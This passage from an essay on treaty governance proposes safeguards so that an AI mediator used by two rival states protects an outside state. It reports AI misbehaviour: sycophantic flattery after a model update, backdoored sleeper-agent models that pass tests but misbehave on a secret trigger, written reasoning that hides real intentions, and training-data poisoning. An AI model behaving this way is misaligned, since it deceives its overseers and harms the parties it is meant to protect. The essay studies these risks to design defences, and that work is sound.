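The Pope & Talbot case was still open because the tribunal had not yet decided on damages. Canada wrote to the tribunal about the note on 10 August, in its *Respondent's Letter to the Tribunal re Interpretation of NAFTA Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). In its May 2002 award, the tribunal wrote that if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. Article 1105 refers to international law in general, whereas the note confined it to customary law.

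But the tribunal did not have to choose, because it found that Canada had breached even the lower standard when its officials aggressively audited the company after it brought its claim. The tribunal awarded the company less than half a million US dollars. Later NAFTA tribunals generally treated the note as binding, although some held that the customary minimum had become more generous since the 1920s.

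C could take some comfort from the tribunal's independence, since arbitrators whom the governments did not control were willing to call the note an amendment. It would take less comfort from the outcome. The note survived because the treaty had given the governments' readings binding force, so the mediator's treaty should do the opposite:

> An agreement between State A and State B about what a protection means does not bind the mediator or any tribunal unless the Outsiders' Council has approved it.

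### Who decides whether outsiders are harmed?

Even a text with a settled meaning has to be applied to facts. If A and B forecast that other suppliers will soon sell C 50,000 chips a year instead of 10,000, they need to license only 25,000 themselves. If those suppliers kept selling only 10,000, C would end up with 35,000 chips instead of 75,000, even though neither the text nor its interpretation had changed.

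Since 1947, world trade law has had a protection for outsiders that depends on such findings. Article XXIV of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a group of countries to remove the tariffs between them if their barriers to trade with other GATT members are no higher than before. For a customs union, whose members share one external tariff, the barriers must be no higher "on the whole". This is analogous to a deal between A and B at C's expense, although the outsiders in this case belonged to GATT themselves.

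GATT members examined each new bloc in a working party, which normally reported by consensus. The bloc's own members took part, so they could prevent a finding against themselves. According to the WTO's 1995 study *Regionalism and the World Trading System*, 69 working parties had completed their reports by the end of 1994. Only six had agreed that a bloc conformed to the rules. The others mostly recorded the members' differing opinions, and the blocs went ahead.

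The European Economic Community set the pattern in the late 1950s. Its six members based their common tariff largely on the simple average of their old tariffs, and other countries disputed that this satisfied Article XXIV. A simple average can raise the duties outsiders pay by a good deal. Suppose one country charges 20% on imports worth $10 million and another charges 4% on imports worth $90 million. Outsiders pay $5.6 million in total. At the simple average of 12%, they would pay $12 million on the same trade. GATT's members put aside the question of whether the Community complied and never settled it.

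Critics could also use the consensus rule to block a finding in favor of a bloc that did comply. But the lack of a finding helped the bloc, because it could start trading on its new terms anyway. Similarly, if A and B sat on the body that measured harm to C, and the mediator could proceed while that body's members disagreed, A and B could keep the mediator running by refusing to agree to any finding of harm.

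WTO members made two changes in the mid-1990s that would also help C. They agreed to assess a customs union's tariffs by weighted averages and the duties actually collected. They also reversed the consensus rule for legal disputes, so that a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Turkey introduced quotas on Indian textiles as it formed a customs union with the European Community. India brought a case, and in 1999 the Appellate Body ruled that Article XXIV did not justify the quotas.

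Findings by the technical panel that tests new chips could work the same way. If the panel found that a deal harmed C, the finding would stand unless A, B and the council all rejected it. The mediator would not draft the disputed term until the panel had reported.

### How would an AI read a treaty?

The mediator would usually be the first to answer such questions. *Treaty-Following AI* considers how an AI agent could interpret the treaty it has to obey. By default, the agent would follow the Vienna Convention's rules and look for the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the treaty. An agent could more easily find loopholes in a text that lists limits without explaining their purpose, so the chip protection should state that it exists to keep C's civilian services running.

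The agent would also have to keep up with later agreements and with how governments apply the treaty, through frequent retraining or by consulting a database. This puts C at risk, because an agent that follows Article 31 faithfully would adopt A and B's new reading of "supply" as soon as they filed it, unless the treaty required it to wait for the council.

When a term has several defensible readings, a neutral judge looks for the best one, but a government's lawyer often picks the one that suits the client. *Treaty-Following AI* expresses doubt that states would deploy agents that gave no weight to the states' own interests in such cases. A shared mediator could hardly favour A over B, because B would object. But a reading that favoured both of them over C, an outsider, would please all the mediator's users, and training that rewards a model for satisfying its users might encourage such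 readings.

Someone could also influence how the mediator reads the protections by publishing material online. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the Pravda network, a group of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to get them into the training data of AI models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network at least 33% of the time. A could similarly publish large amounts of legal commentary claiming that universities are not civilian users. To guard against this, the mediator could rely only on an authenticated record of rulings and approved readings.

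The article's main remedy is a special court or arbitral body whose rulings the agents would follow. It could decide real disputes and also rule on hypothetical cases, so that agents would have precedents before they needed them. The article warns that such a body might drift from what the states intended and lead them to withdraw. The article also describes this flexibility as an advantage, since judges can adapt a text that would otherwise become outdated.

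Two mediators could agree on what the words mean and still apply them by different methods. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that an AI should sometimes follow a fixed rule and sometimes simulate the bargain that the affected people would reach, depending on how much effort the case deserves. In their formal version, the best bargain maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without cooperation. If A and B would sell C nothing without a deal, leaving it with 10,000 chips, then a bargain that gave C 30,000 would count as a gain. The fixed rule would forbid the same bargain as a 70% cut. If engineers replaced the fixed rule with simulated bargaining during a routine update, C could lose most of its protection without any change to the text.

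### One text, different behaviour

AI companies already train models to follow written specifications, so there is some evidence of how far a text determines what a model does. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which these specifications give unclear guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request asked for a punchy promise, with no caveats, to a company's board that moving to the cloud would certainly halve its computing costs.

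This produced more than 410,000 requests, and 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them. Another AI model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). In a set of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes a detailed specification called the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave three AI judges the full text and had them decide by majority vote whether the five models' responses complied with it. The researchers drew 1,000 requests at random from the whole collection and another 1,000 on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

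| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five responses complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one response was non-compliant or ambiguous | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five responses were non-compliant or ambiguous | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Sometimes the text left no good option, because helping the user would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. In other cases, very different responses all complied with the text. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

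The judges also disagreed about what the specification required. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48.1%, OpenAI's o3 in 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated the response acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission itself as inaccurate. A mediator would face a similar question if A and B asked for a forecast of C's supply that left out repair parts.

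These figures don't show how often a mediator would misapply a protection. Zhang and colleagues deliberately sought difficult requests, and a numerical rule leaves less room for interpretation than a rule to be objective. The five models also differed in size and training, so the text can't explain all their disagreements, and newer models may follow a specification more consistently. But the study shows that models can share a specification and behave differently. If A and B replaced the mediator's model, C would have no reason to assume that the new one would refuse the same drafts.

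An ordinary model update can have the same effect as an amendment. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI's Model Spec still contained a rule against flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said its pre-release tests had not specifically measured this behaviour, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

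### How AI companies revise their texts

OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. It posts the new versions publicly, so anyone can compare them. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in various countries on how its models should behave and adopted some changes in response. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023, and that year it also trained a research model using a constitution based on the views of about 1,000 Americans. In January 2026 it replaced Claude's constitution with a much longer one, after seeking comments from outside experts and from Claude models.

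In each case the company decides what to change. The public can comment, but no outside body has to approve a revision. Users are therefore in much the same position as C would be if A and B could amend the protections themselves and published their amendments. This may be reasonable for a commercial product that users can stop using, but it would be a poor model for the mediator because C would have no way to avoid its effects.

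The published texts also do not fully describe the models in use. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some that it trains for specialised uses, and a model for two governments might well be one of those. A company's staff can also change a model's standing instructions without changing the published principles. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If A and B hired a company to run the mediator, the treaty would have to bar the company from making such changes without the same approval that A and B need.

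### An interpreter the rivals do not appoint alone

A tribunal with final authority over what the protections mean is the easiest safeguard to set up now, because states have long experience of arbitration. A and B could jointly appoint one arbitrator, the council could appoint another, and those two arbitrators could choose a chair. If they couldn't agree, the chair would be chosen by an outside official, such as the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

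Outsiders would not have to be states to bring a case. In 2008 Sudan's government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, a former rebel group, took a dispute over the boundaries of the Abyei region to arbitration at the same institution, and the tribunal ruled about a year later. A people inside B could similarly bring a case if the treaty allowed it.

A year is too long for A and B to wait for every doubtful term. A duty arbitrator at the tribunal could give a provisional answer within, say, ten days. The mediator would refuse to draft the term until then, which would give A and B a reason to bring hard questions early.

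The rivals could still stop the tribunal from working by refusing to appoint anyone. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The outside official should therefore be able to fill any seat that stays empty for more than about a month.

### Test cases that outsiders write

The council could also write test cases and run them on the mediator before every update takes effect. The cases might include the original chip deal, the same deal disguised as a licensing review, and a deal that bans a fourth state from reselling chips to C. The council would have to rerun the tests whenever the model, the standing instructions or the screening program changed.

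This is feasible now. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which shows that companies can give outside bodies early access. The cases need lawyers and engineers more than expensive computers.

The hardest part may be agreeing on the right answers, since even capable AI judges disagree about what a text requires. A, B and the council could settle a few hundred cases together and attach them to the core as an annex. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in context, which includes its annexes, so the cases would limit new readings as well as test new models. If the annex established that rented chips do not count as supply, A and B would find it hard to claim later that they do.

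A model trained on published cases might handle those correctly but get similar ones wrong, so the council should also keep some cases secret and replace them after each round. If the mediator handled 300 randomly chosen secret cases without an error, the council could be 95% confident that the mediator's error rate on cases of that kind was below 1%. The council could also run a case twice, swapping the names of C and a friend of the rivals the second time. If the mediator protected the friend but not C, it would not be following the text.

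Tests are much better at catching accidents than deception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A and B could in principle train a mediator that enforced the protection in every test but ignored it when a draft contained a secret phrase, and the council would be very unlikely to guess the phrase.

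### Published reasons

The mediator could give reasons each time it decided that a protection did or did not apply. Models can already produce such reasons easily, and C could use them to notice that the mediator had begun treating universities as military users. A and B would want to keep the reasons confidential during negotiations, but the council could see them immediately and publish them when the agreement was signed.

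The model's published reasons might not be its real ones. *Treaty-Following AI* reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning can contain misleading rationalisations, and that training a model not to express bad intentions can teach it to hide them. It suggests that states could instead test the agents until they were satisfied with the conclusions, whatever process produced them. Published reasons would therefore mainly help the council decide which new test cases to write. The tribunal's reasons would be more useful for holding somebody responsible, because its members can be questioned and replaced.

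### Is the approved model the one running?

All these checks are useless if A and B have one model approved and run another. Cryptographic fingerprints are a simple way to solve part of this problem. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A, B and the council could each store the fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with the fingerprint of the installed one. The fingerprint should also cover the standing instructions, the screening program and the databases the mediator consults, because the same model can behave differently when any of these change.

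Someone still has to confirm that the computer uses the file with the right fingerprint. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests checking whether anyone has modified a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and randomly comparing its legal judgments with those of a certified outside agent. The paper also mentions secure facilities where foreign governments can inspect a company's source code.

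Britain had such a facility for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei opened it in 2010 and paid for it, and British officials supervised the work. In 2018 the facility's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because Huawei's process for building software made it hard to confirm that the code inspectors had examined matched the code in British networks. The inspectors had been working on this problem for years, with Huawei's cooperation and on ordinary software.

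Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they are running. This works reasonably well against someone who attacks over a network, but less well against the machine's owner. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which A and B would have.

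For now, the most credible arrangement would be a dedicated computer in a third country, with inspectors from A, B and the council present whenever anyone installed or repaired anything. The rivals might accept part of this because each would fear that the other had tampered with the mediator. But the rivals would not protect C against a change they both wanted, so the council's inspectors would need the power to keep the machine switched off until they had checked it. This power would work like the third signature on an update, but it would apply to the running system.

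The inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the mediator's past cases on the council's own copy of the approved model. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same request, so they would have to run each case several times and look for differences too large to be due to chance. This would detect a substituted model fairly well. To keep the rivals' negotiating positions secret, the inspectors could work in a sealed room and report only whether the results matched.

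Nobody yet knows how to carry the protections reliably from one generation of models to the next. *Treaty-Following AI* asks whether a treaty could require every future model to comply, or whether a certified model could be locked against change, and leaves both questions open. A locked model would be easier to verify, but A and B would soon have better models of their own. The treaty could require the old model and its proposed successor to both run on the same drafts for six months. The tribunal would then examine each case in which only the old model refused. Such a difference would not have to disqualify the new model, since the old one may sometimes have been wrong, but A and B would have to explain it before switching.
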